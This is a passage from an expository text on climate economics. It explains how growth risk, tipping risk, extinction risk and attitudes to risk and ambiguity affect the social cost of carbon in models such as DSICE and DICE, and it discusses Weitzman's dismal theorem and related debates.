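The results so far assume that only tipping can disturb the economy. Cai and colleagues also built a version of DSICE in which productivity has random yearly shocks and longer swings between fast and slow growth. They chose the shocks to match fluctuations in consumption between 1930 and 2008. The table shows the 2005 SCC in this version without tipping, in dollars per tC, as reported in the 2017 revision.

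| ψ | No growth risk | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 39 | 49 | 60 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 94 | 86 | 71 | 61 | 57 |
| 2 | 111 | 99 | 76 | 62 | 57 |

Higher risk aversion (γ) now raises the SCC when ψ is low and lowers it when ψ is high. To find out why, Cai and colleagues considered a planner with infinite γ, who plans for the worst case and so behaves as if productivity will decline forever. A planner with finite γ acts as if growth will be somewhat below its average.

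Lower expected growth has two effects on the SCC. It makes the future economy smaller, so a loss of a given percentage costs fewer dollars. It also makes future people less rich, so each dollar they lose counts for more. Subtracting growth from the Ramsey rate shows which effect is stronger:

r − g = ρ + (1/ψ − 1) · g

This is the net rate at which the planner discounts a loss that is a share of output. Lower growth reduces the rate and raises the SCC if ψ is below 1, and does the opposite if ψ is above 1. In DSICE, the switch happens somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 rather than exactly at 1.

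At γ = 10, the SCC is between $60 and $62 per tC for every ψ in the table. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that the planner's caution cancels out expected growth, so g is effectively zero and ψ no longer affects the SCC.

A more risk-averse planner saves more in every case, but does not always spend more on cutting emissions. At ψ = 1.5, raising risk aversion (γ) from 2 to 10 increases investment from about 29% to 32% of output, while spending on emission cuts falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. This is because capital is useful even if growth is low, while emission cuts save the most money if the economy grows rich.

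With both kinds of risk, γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, the SCC is $124 per tC, compared with $61 for growth risk alone and $188 for tipping alone. Cai and colleagues note that the combined figure is the average of the other two and warn against studying the risks separately. Adding tipping to the model doubles the SCC whether growth is certain (from $94 to $188) or uncertain (from $61 to $124). Growth risk reduces the SCC by about a third, with or without tipping.

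Growth risk can reverse the effect of risk aversion. In the 2015 version, for a known 5% loss over 50 years and ψ = 1.5, raising γ from 2 to 10 lowers the SCC from $155 to $116 per tC ($42 to $32 per tCO2). The fall is smaller in the 2017 revision, from about $156 to $124 per tC. The response to tipping does not weaken as γ rises. In the 2015 figures, tipping raises the SCC by 82% at γ = 2 and by 90% at γ = 10, relative to growth risk alone.

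Three changes weaken or remove the reversal:

- **Shorter growth swings.** When good and bad periods last less long, the same increase in γ lowers the SCC only from $162 to $133 per tC.
- **A severe tipping event.** For an uncertain 10% loss over five years with a hazard factor of 0.0045, the SCC rises from $331 to $354.
- **A low ψ.** At ψ = 0.5, the SCC for the 5% loss doubles from $55 to $112.

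Cai's 2025 review confirms that in the published article, too, the effect of γ under growth risk depends on ψ. *The risk-adjusted carbon price* reaches a compatible conclusion with a different method. It derives an SCC formula with separate adjustments for uncertain growth, climate sensitivity and damage, and for the correlations between them.

Growth risk also makes the future carbon price much harder to predict. In the 2017 results, the SCC in 2100 has a standard deviation of $105 per tC when tipping is the only risk and $316 when growth is also uncertain. This uncertainty matters to investors in technology to remove CO2 from the air, even if a planner who cares only about today's price can ignore it.

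These results weaken the case for the highest SCCs from models with tipping alone, such as the $146 per tCO2 with five tipping points. These estimates use a γ of 10 but leave out the growth risk that justified it.

### The risk-aversion puzzle

Economists use the term "risk-aversion puzzle" for the finding that risk aversion (γ) has surprisingly little effect on the social cost of carbon (SCC), even when it is separate from intertemporal substitution (ψ). Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno found this when they put Epstein–Zin preferences into DICE. Belaia, Funke and Glanemann found it again in a model that includes a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation, where one might expect risk aversion to matter more.

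Taconet and colleagues explain the puzzle by the size of the losses. The collapse in Belaia and colleagues' model costs less than 4.5% of output. By the approximation above, the risk part is then at most 7% of the expected part at γ = 3 and 22% at γ = 10. Ordinary warming damage also makes up much of the SCC, so the risk part is an even smaller share of the total.

The paper uses two simplified cases to show how the effect of risk aversion (γ) depends on the size of the loss. Both start with a social cost of carbon (SCC) of 100 at γ = 1 and assume that the part due to pure risk grows in proportion to γ. For a 5% loss, pure risk makes up 0.5 of the 100, so raising γ to 20 increases the SCC to 109.5. For a 50% loss, pure risk makes up 30 of the 100, and the same change in γ increases the SCC to 670. In the full model, the risk part grows even faster than γ.

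The shape of the damage function could matter as well as the size of the damage. Taconet and colleagues cite work by Crost and Traeger in which uncertainty about how steeply damage rises with temperature affects policy more than uncertainty about its level. This fits the general formula, since steeper damage makes the variance grow faster with emissions. But when Taconet and colleagues let tipping make the damage function steeper, expected damage still explained most of the SCC unless both the extra damage and γ were very high. This is probably because a planner can still limit such damage after tipping by limiting further warming, but can't reduce a permanent loss of productivity.

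Uncertainty can still be important for climate policy despite the puzzle. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) models a planner who has Epstein–Zin preferences and faces uncertain damage from many sources, including tipping points. The planner makes decisions at a series of dates up to 2250 and learns more about the damage over time. The optimal carbon price starts high and then declines, and warming in the preferred case stays in line with the 1.5 °C target.

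Yet when Bauer and colleagues drew the discount rate, risk aversion (γ) and the pace of technical progress at random, the discount rate explained most of the variation in the near-term carbon price, while technical progress mattered most later on. The exact degree of risk aversion mattered less than the discount rate for the near-term price, even though the model was built around risk.

### When γ matters

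The table shows how the SCC for 2005, in dollars per tonne of carbon, changes when γ rises from 2 to 10. The hazard factor is 0.0025 in the rows with tipping alone and 0.0035 in the last two rows. The last two rows come from the 2015 version of the paper by Cai and colleagues, and the others come from the 2017 revision.

| Risks in the model | ψ | γ = 2 | γ = 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping: 2.5% loss over 200 years | 1.5 | 111 | 112 | +1% |
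| Tipping: 10% loss over 200 years | 1.5 | 174 | 195 | +12% |
| Tipping: 10% loss over 5 years | 1.5 | 275 | 349 | +27% |
| Tipping: uncertain loss averaging 10%, over 5 years | 1.5 | 285 | 413 | +45% |
| Growth only | 0.5 | 39 | 60 | +54% |
| Growth only | 1.5 | 86 | 61 | −29% |
| Growth and tipping: 5% loss over 50 years | 0.5 | 55 | 112 | +104% |
| Growth and tipping: 5% loss over 50 years | 1.5 | 155 | 116 | −25% |

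## Extreme losses, extinction and other attitudes to risk

Risk aversion usually has a modest effect on the carbon price when tipping losses are 10% or less, but a larger effect when losses are extreme. The table shows the share of consumption a planner would give up to remove a 0.5% chance of a loss, calculated with the certainty-equivalent formula.

| Loss if the event happens | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
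|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 38% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 82% |
| 99% | 33% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 99.8% |

With γ = 2, the planner would pay only slightly more than the expected loss to avoid the first event, but most of world consumption to avoid the last. The price therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be, which economists know least about.

### The dismal theorem

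Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that no finite amount of data can remove this difficulty. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. He asks how much present consumption society would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. This amount is proportional to the average of c^(−φ), where c is future consumption and φ is the single curvature parameter, as in DICE. The amount becomes enormous if c might be close to zero.

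The argument runs as follows:

1. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, with present consumption set at 1. Suppose Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and a known spread s. The extra unit is then worth exp(−ρ − φμ + ½φ²s²), where ρ covers the whole interval between the periods. This is a finite number.
2. In reality, nobody knows s. It represents something like the strength of the climate's response to CO2, which society has to estimate from a limited number of studies.
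3. Averaging over all the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student t-distribution, which has fatter tails. With ten degrees of freedom, an outcome five units below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for the normal distribution.
4. As Y falls, its probability shrinks only like a power of Y, while the value of an extra unit, exp(−φY), grows exponentially. The exponential eventually wins, so the average is infinite.
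5. More studies make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law as long as their number is finite.

To obtain a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, based on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption people will trade for a small reduction in their risk of death. For one person, this value is roughly 100 times yearly consumption. If λ is the corresponding multiple for civilisation, the floor at φ = 2 is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption, or about 1% for λ = 100 and 0.1% for λ = 1,000. His dismal theorem is that the value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ rises, however much data society has.

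With φ = 2, the share of consumption that society would pay to remove a probability q of falling to the floor is

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

For q = 0.5% and λ = 1,000, this gives the 83% that Weitzman reports. The result is 33% for λ = 100 and 98% for λ = 10,000, and there is no obvious way to choose between these values of λ.

Weitzman suggests that the debate about discounting may matter less than the debate about extreme outcomes, but his 83% figure leaves out discounting. If the catastrophe is 200 years away and ρ is 1.5% a year, the same calculation gives about 20%. Weitzman accepts that, for any fixed λ, a catastrophe far enough in the future carries little weight.

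His temperature estimates are also open to question. He drew on 22 studies behind a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and added an allowance for carbon that warming itself releases. He estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10 °C of warming and about a 1% chance of causing more than 20 °C, but he called these figures extremely crude. The panel's 2021 assessment gave a narrower range, with 2 to 5 °C of warming very likely for a doubling of CO2. The theorem depends only on the lack of a known limit to the loss, not on the exact temperature figures.

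### Nordhaus's objections

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) explains why.

One objection is that fat tails are not enough to make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k. Expected utility is then finite if k + 2 − φ is positive. At φ = 2, it is finite for every positive k, while at φ = 3.5 and k = 1 it is infinite. In this example consumption has the fat tail, whereas in Weitzman's model the logarithm of consumption has it, which makes near-zero consumption far more likely. The example therefore does not refute the theorem, but it shows that whether the expected loss is infinite depends heavily on which variable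 has the fat tail, a technical choice that no data can settle.

Nordhaus also objects to the utility function. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however unlikely the impact. He considers this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as Weitzman's floor does. Weitzman replies that any such limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the modeller puts the limit.

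Another objection is that the theorem contains no policy. If no available technology could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence, even if the expected loss from them were infinite. This argument is weaker for the climate, because cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming.

Nordhaus then looks for evidence of a fat tail. He finds that past climates put a fairly high but secure upper limit on the climate's sensitivity to CO2, and that historical collapses in consumption have not been extreme enough for the theorem to apply. Those collapses are weak evidence about the climate, since none resulted from warming on the scale that worries Weitzman.

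In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his response to Nordhaus's 2009 paper, Weitzman turned to the damage function. Functions that give similar losses for small amounts of warming can differ enormously at high temperatures, where there are no observations to choose between them. In DICE, warming removes a share of consumption, so a richer world can make up for it by consuming more. If warming instead reduces welfare by an amount that does not shrink as people grow richer, the optimal emission cuts in the model are much larger, even without uncertainty. Weitzman added that DICE uses the same utility function that Nordhaus criticises.

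For a modeller, the most useful part of the exchange is a test of whether very rare events should affect policy, which Nordhaus illustrates with earthquakes. A planner deciding how far from a fault to allow building might work out the safe distance for earthquakes that happen once a century, then once in a thousand years, and so on. If the distance settles at about 100 metres, the planner can ignore the rarest earthquakes, but if it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the tail determines the policy.

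### Why DSICE gives finite answers

DSICE limits how much output the world can lose. The five events in the 2016 version together reduce output by 38%. In the version with an uncertain final damage level, the largest possible loss is 17.7%, even when the mean loss is 10% and q is 0.4. Consumption never comes close to zero, so the SCC is finite without any estimate of what civilisation is worth.

Cai and colleagues argue that tail probabilities are hard to estimate, which weakens the case that Weitzman and others make for strict policy. They add that a high carbon price does not depend on extreme disasters. When economic growth is also uncertain, a tipping event with an average loss of 10% can justify an SCC of $354 per tC ($97 per tCO2).

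This is a good answer to the view that only the end of civilisation could justify a high carbon price. It does not answer Weitzman's argument, because the SCC keeps rising as the assumed loss grows, and the amount that tipping adds to it rises faster than the loss. A modeller who thinks a 60% loss is possible, even if unlikely, therefore can't assume that runs with smaller losses give nearly the right price.

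### Several catastrophes at once

Threats other than climate change might also justify a large sacrifice. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the case for averting one catastrophe depends on which others society faces and which of those it averts.

Suppose two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future. With φ = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/present consumption + 1/future consumption).

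| Policy | Consumption now | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to avert exactly one of the two catastrophes. While both threaten, society would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert one, because the other will leave people poor in the future and make any further loss more painful. Once the first has been averted, averting the second is worth only 33% of consumption, which is less than it costs.

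The full model allows many kinds of catastrophe, which strike at random and can recur. Let w be the share of consumption that society would pay to avert one kind, and τ the share that averting it costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−φ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−φ) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s). If society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1, catastrophe 2 is worth averting only if

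B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

At φ = 2, the hurdle for the second project is 1.05 if the first is worth 5% of consumption, and 1.67 if the first is worth 40%. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis is therefore adequate for modest threats but misleading for very large ones.

Starting with the most attractive project can also lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which averting one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of two others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better, but averting only the second and third is best.

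Higher risk aversion can reduce the number of catastrophes worth averting. Suppose there are many small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Society should avert 17 of them if risk aversion, φ, is 2, nine if it is 3 and six if it is 4. Each payment leaves society poorer, so the next one reduces welfare more, and this effect is stronger when φ is higher. The example holds the 2% fixed, although in the full model it would also change with φ. With logarithmic utility, the usual rule of averting every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost still works.

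These results apply to the choice between climate policy and, for example, preparing for pandemics or preventing nuclear terrorism, but much less to the choice of which tipping point to prevent. Cutting emissions lowers the hazards of tipping in the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and the ice sheets together, so a planner does not have to pay separately for each. Other catastrophes can even raise the value of climate policy, as long as society does not avert them.

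### Warming and human extinction

A loss of output, however large, leaves people alive to bear it. Méjean and colleagues instead study a catastrophe that ends humanity. Their yearly hazard of extinction is

p = p₀ + b · max(0, T − 1)

with a maximum of 1. Here T is warming since preindustrial times, p₀ is a background risk of 0.1% a year that climate policy cannot change, and b is the extra risk per degree. The hazard has the same straight-line shape and 1 °C floor as in DSICE. Since there is almost no evidence on its size, Méjean and colleagues try values of b from 0.0000001 to 0.01. If warming stays at 2 °C, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 90% at the lowest value, 82% at b = 0.001 and 33% at b = 0.01.

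Extinction determines how many people will ever live, so the planner needs a view on the value of additional lives. If N people live in total, the welfare of that history is

U = N^(a−1) × sum over all N people of [u(c) − u(c̄)]

The function u is the usual utility function, with φ as inequality aversion. The threshold c̄ is the level of consumption above which a life counts as a gain. The parameter a expresses the planner's population ethics:

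- At a = 1, the planner is a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, so an extra good life always makes the history better.
- At a = 0, the planner is an average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per person and not about how many people live.
- Values in between give some weight to numbers.

The planner maximises the expected value of U with no pure time preference, so later generations count for less only because they may never exist. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected future of about 1,000 years. Adding pure time preference of ρ = 1.5% a year would shorten the effective horizon to about 60 years. Méjean and colleagues run the model for 10,000 years because a shorter run could leave out the main benefit of preventing extinction and so bias the results towards doing nothing.

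They compare three policies: no emission cuts beyond past trends, a 3 °C limit and a 2 °C limit. The table shows which policy the planner prefers when the model also includes ordinary climate damage.

| Extra hazard per °C (b) | Population ethics | φ = 1 | φ = 2 | φ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average, a = 0.1 or total | 2 °C | 3 °C | No policy |
| 0.000001 | Average | 2 °C | 3 °C | No policy |
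| 0.000001 | a = 0.1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| 0.000001 | Total | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 0.00001 | Average | 2 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| 0.00001 | a = 0.1 or total | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 0.0001 | Average, a = 0.1 or total | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Total utilitarians favour strict policy even when the risk is tiny. At b = 0.000001, holding warming at 2 °C instead of 3 °C for a century lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 10,000. They still favour strict policy because extinction would prevent every later life, and in this model those lives are good. Average utilitarians do not count the missing lives themselves as a loss. Extinction still lowers average welfare, because later generations would have been richer than earlier ones, but this loss matters much less to them.

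Inequality aversion has two opposing effects. Future people are richer, so a planner with a high φ is reluctant to ask the poorer present generation to pay for them, which is why strict policy loses support as φ rises in the top row. But a high φ also means that extra consumption adds little to the welfare of rich people, while their existence still has value. The planner then cares more about whether future people will live at all than about how rich they will be. At b = 0.000001 and a = 0.1, the preferred policy therefore moves from 2 °C to 3 °C and back to 2 °C as φ rises. Méjean and colleagues suggest that people with opposite views on inequality could agree on an ambitious climate target.

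An extremely high hazard has the reverse effect. If each degree adds more than about 50 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction, the planner gives up on emission cuts because future generations are unlikely to exist whatever anyone does.

A higher a raises the amount at stake, which is the value of all the lives that extinction would prevent, but unlike a higher γ, it doesn't make the planner more averse to risk. A total utilitarian with φ = 1 chooses the 2 °C limit at every hazard in the table. The model's weakness is that the preferred policy can depend on differences between probabilities that nobody can measure, a problem that Nordhaus and Weitzman argued about. The results show which ethical views make a small risk of extinction important, but they don't provide a carbon price.

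### When all generations lose together

Temporal risk aversion is a dislike of futures in which every generation is badly off. Suppose a generation's utility is 1 if it does well and 0 if it does badly, and compare two gambles over two generations. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both do well or both do badly. In the second, the toss decides which one does well. Each generation has a 50% chance of doing well in either gamble, so a planner who adds up expected utilities is indifferent between them. A temporally risk-averse planner prefers the second because it rules out both generations doing badly.

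One way to express this is to apply a further curve to the total utility of all generations, U:

welfare = −E[exp(−θU)]

Here θ measures the strength of the aversion. The second gamble always gives a total utility of 1. The first gives either 0 or 2, and a planner with θ = 1 values it the same as a guaranteed total of 0.57.

Tipping resembles the first gamble, because an irreversible loss hits every later generation. Fillon, Guivarch and Taconet (2023), in *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion*, find that this attitude raises the SCC by 30% in their benchmark case, in which tipping causes an irreversible 10% increase in economic damage. The effect grows sharply with the size of the damage. The 30% increase is similar to the effect of raising γ from 2 to 10 in the 2017 version of DSICE, which increases the SCC by 12% to 27% for a known 10% loss. The comparison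 is rough, since each figure depends on how strong an aversion the modeller assumes.

Unlike a higher φ in DICE, temporal risk aversion does not change how the planner compares a rich generation with a poor one, and it has no effect on policy if there is no risk. Epstein–Zin preferences are closer to temporal risk aversion, because a γ above 1/ψ also makes the planner dislike losses that persist. But this condition also makes the planner willing to pay for early information that it cannot use, which the simple formula above does not.

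### When the hazard itself is unknown

The parameter γ describes attitudes to gambles with known odds, but the odds of tipping are uncertain, as the wide ranges in the Kriegler survey showed. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds, beyond any dislike of the gamble itself.

In this example, a 30% loss of consumption has a probability of either zero or 20%, and both are equally plausible. An ordinary planner uses the average probability, 10%, and with γ = 2 would pay 4.1% of consumption to avoid the gamble. An ambiguity-averse planner first calculates the certainty equivalent for each probability, which is 1 for zero and 0.921 for 20%. The planner then combines the two values using a second aversion parameter. If that parameter is 10, the planner would pay 4.7%, as if the probability of the loss were 11.6%.

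Raising γ to 10 would instead increase the payment to 12.7%, whether or not the planner knew the odds. Ambiguity aversion makes no difference when the probability is known to be 10%. In this example, it gives the planner much less reason to avoid the loss than an equally high γ does.

In *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), Lemoine and Traeger add ambiguity aversion to their model of an unknown temperature threshold and find a similarly small effect, a slight rise in the optimal carbon tax. Ambiguity aversion affects the tax because the policy changes the chance of tipping and because the policy's value differs before and after tipping. In theory, ambiguity aversion could also lower the tax, for example if the planner gives more weight to the possibility that tipping is unavoidable and so has less reason to pay to prevent it.

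Some forms of pessimism are equivalent to a higher γ. In *Optimal Climate Policy for a Pessimistic Social Planner*, Valentini and Vitale (2014) study a planner who worries especially about extreme, unlikely events. They show that under certain conditions these preferences match Epstein–Zin utility. This planner cuts emissions sharply and early whatever the discount rate, even though the model uses a normal distribution, which has thin tails. In DICE and DSICE, by contrast, discounting usually matters more than risk aversion. The difference may come from the simpler linear-quadratic form of Valentini and Vitale's model.

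Weitzman doubts that economists need a separate concept of ambiguity aversion, because in his model uncertainty about the probabilities already fattens the tail and makes a planner without such aversion far more cautious. His argument relies on losses having no known limit. If tipping causes a fixed loss of 10%, the same planner looking one year ahead needs only the average hazard, and uncertainty about the hazard does not affect the decision.

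Over longer periods, uncertainty about the hazard can even make tipping less likely than it would be at the average hazard. Suppose the hazard factor is equally likely to be 0.0010 or 0.0053, the optimistic and pessimistic values that Lontzek and colleagues derived for low warming. The chance of tipping during a century at 3 °C is then 42%, compared with 47% if the factor were known to equal their average. After a century without tipping, the probability that the higher value is correct falls from 50% to 30%, but DSICE leaves out this kind of learning.
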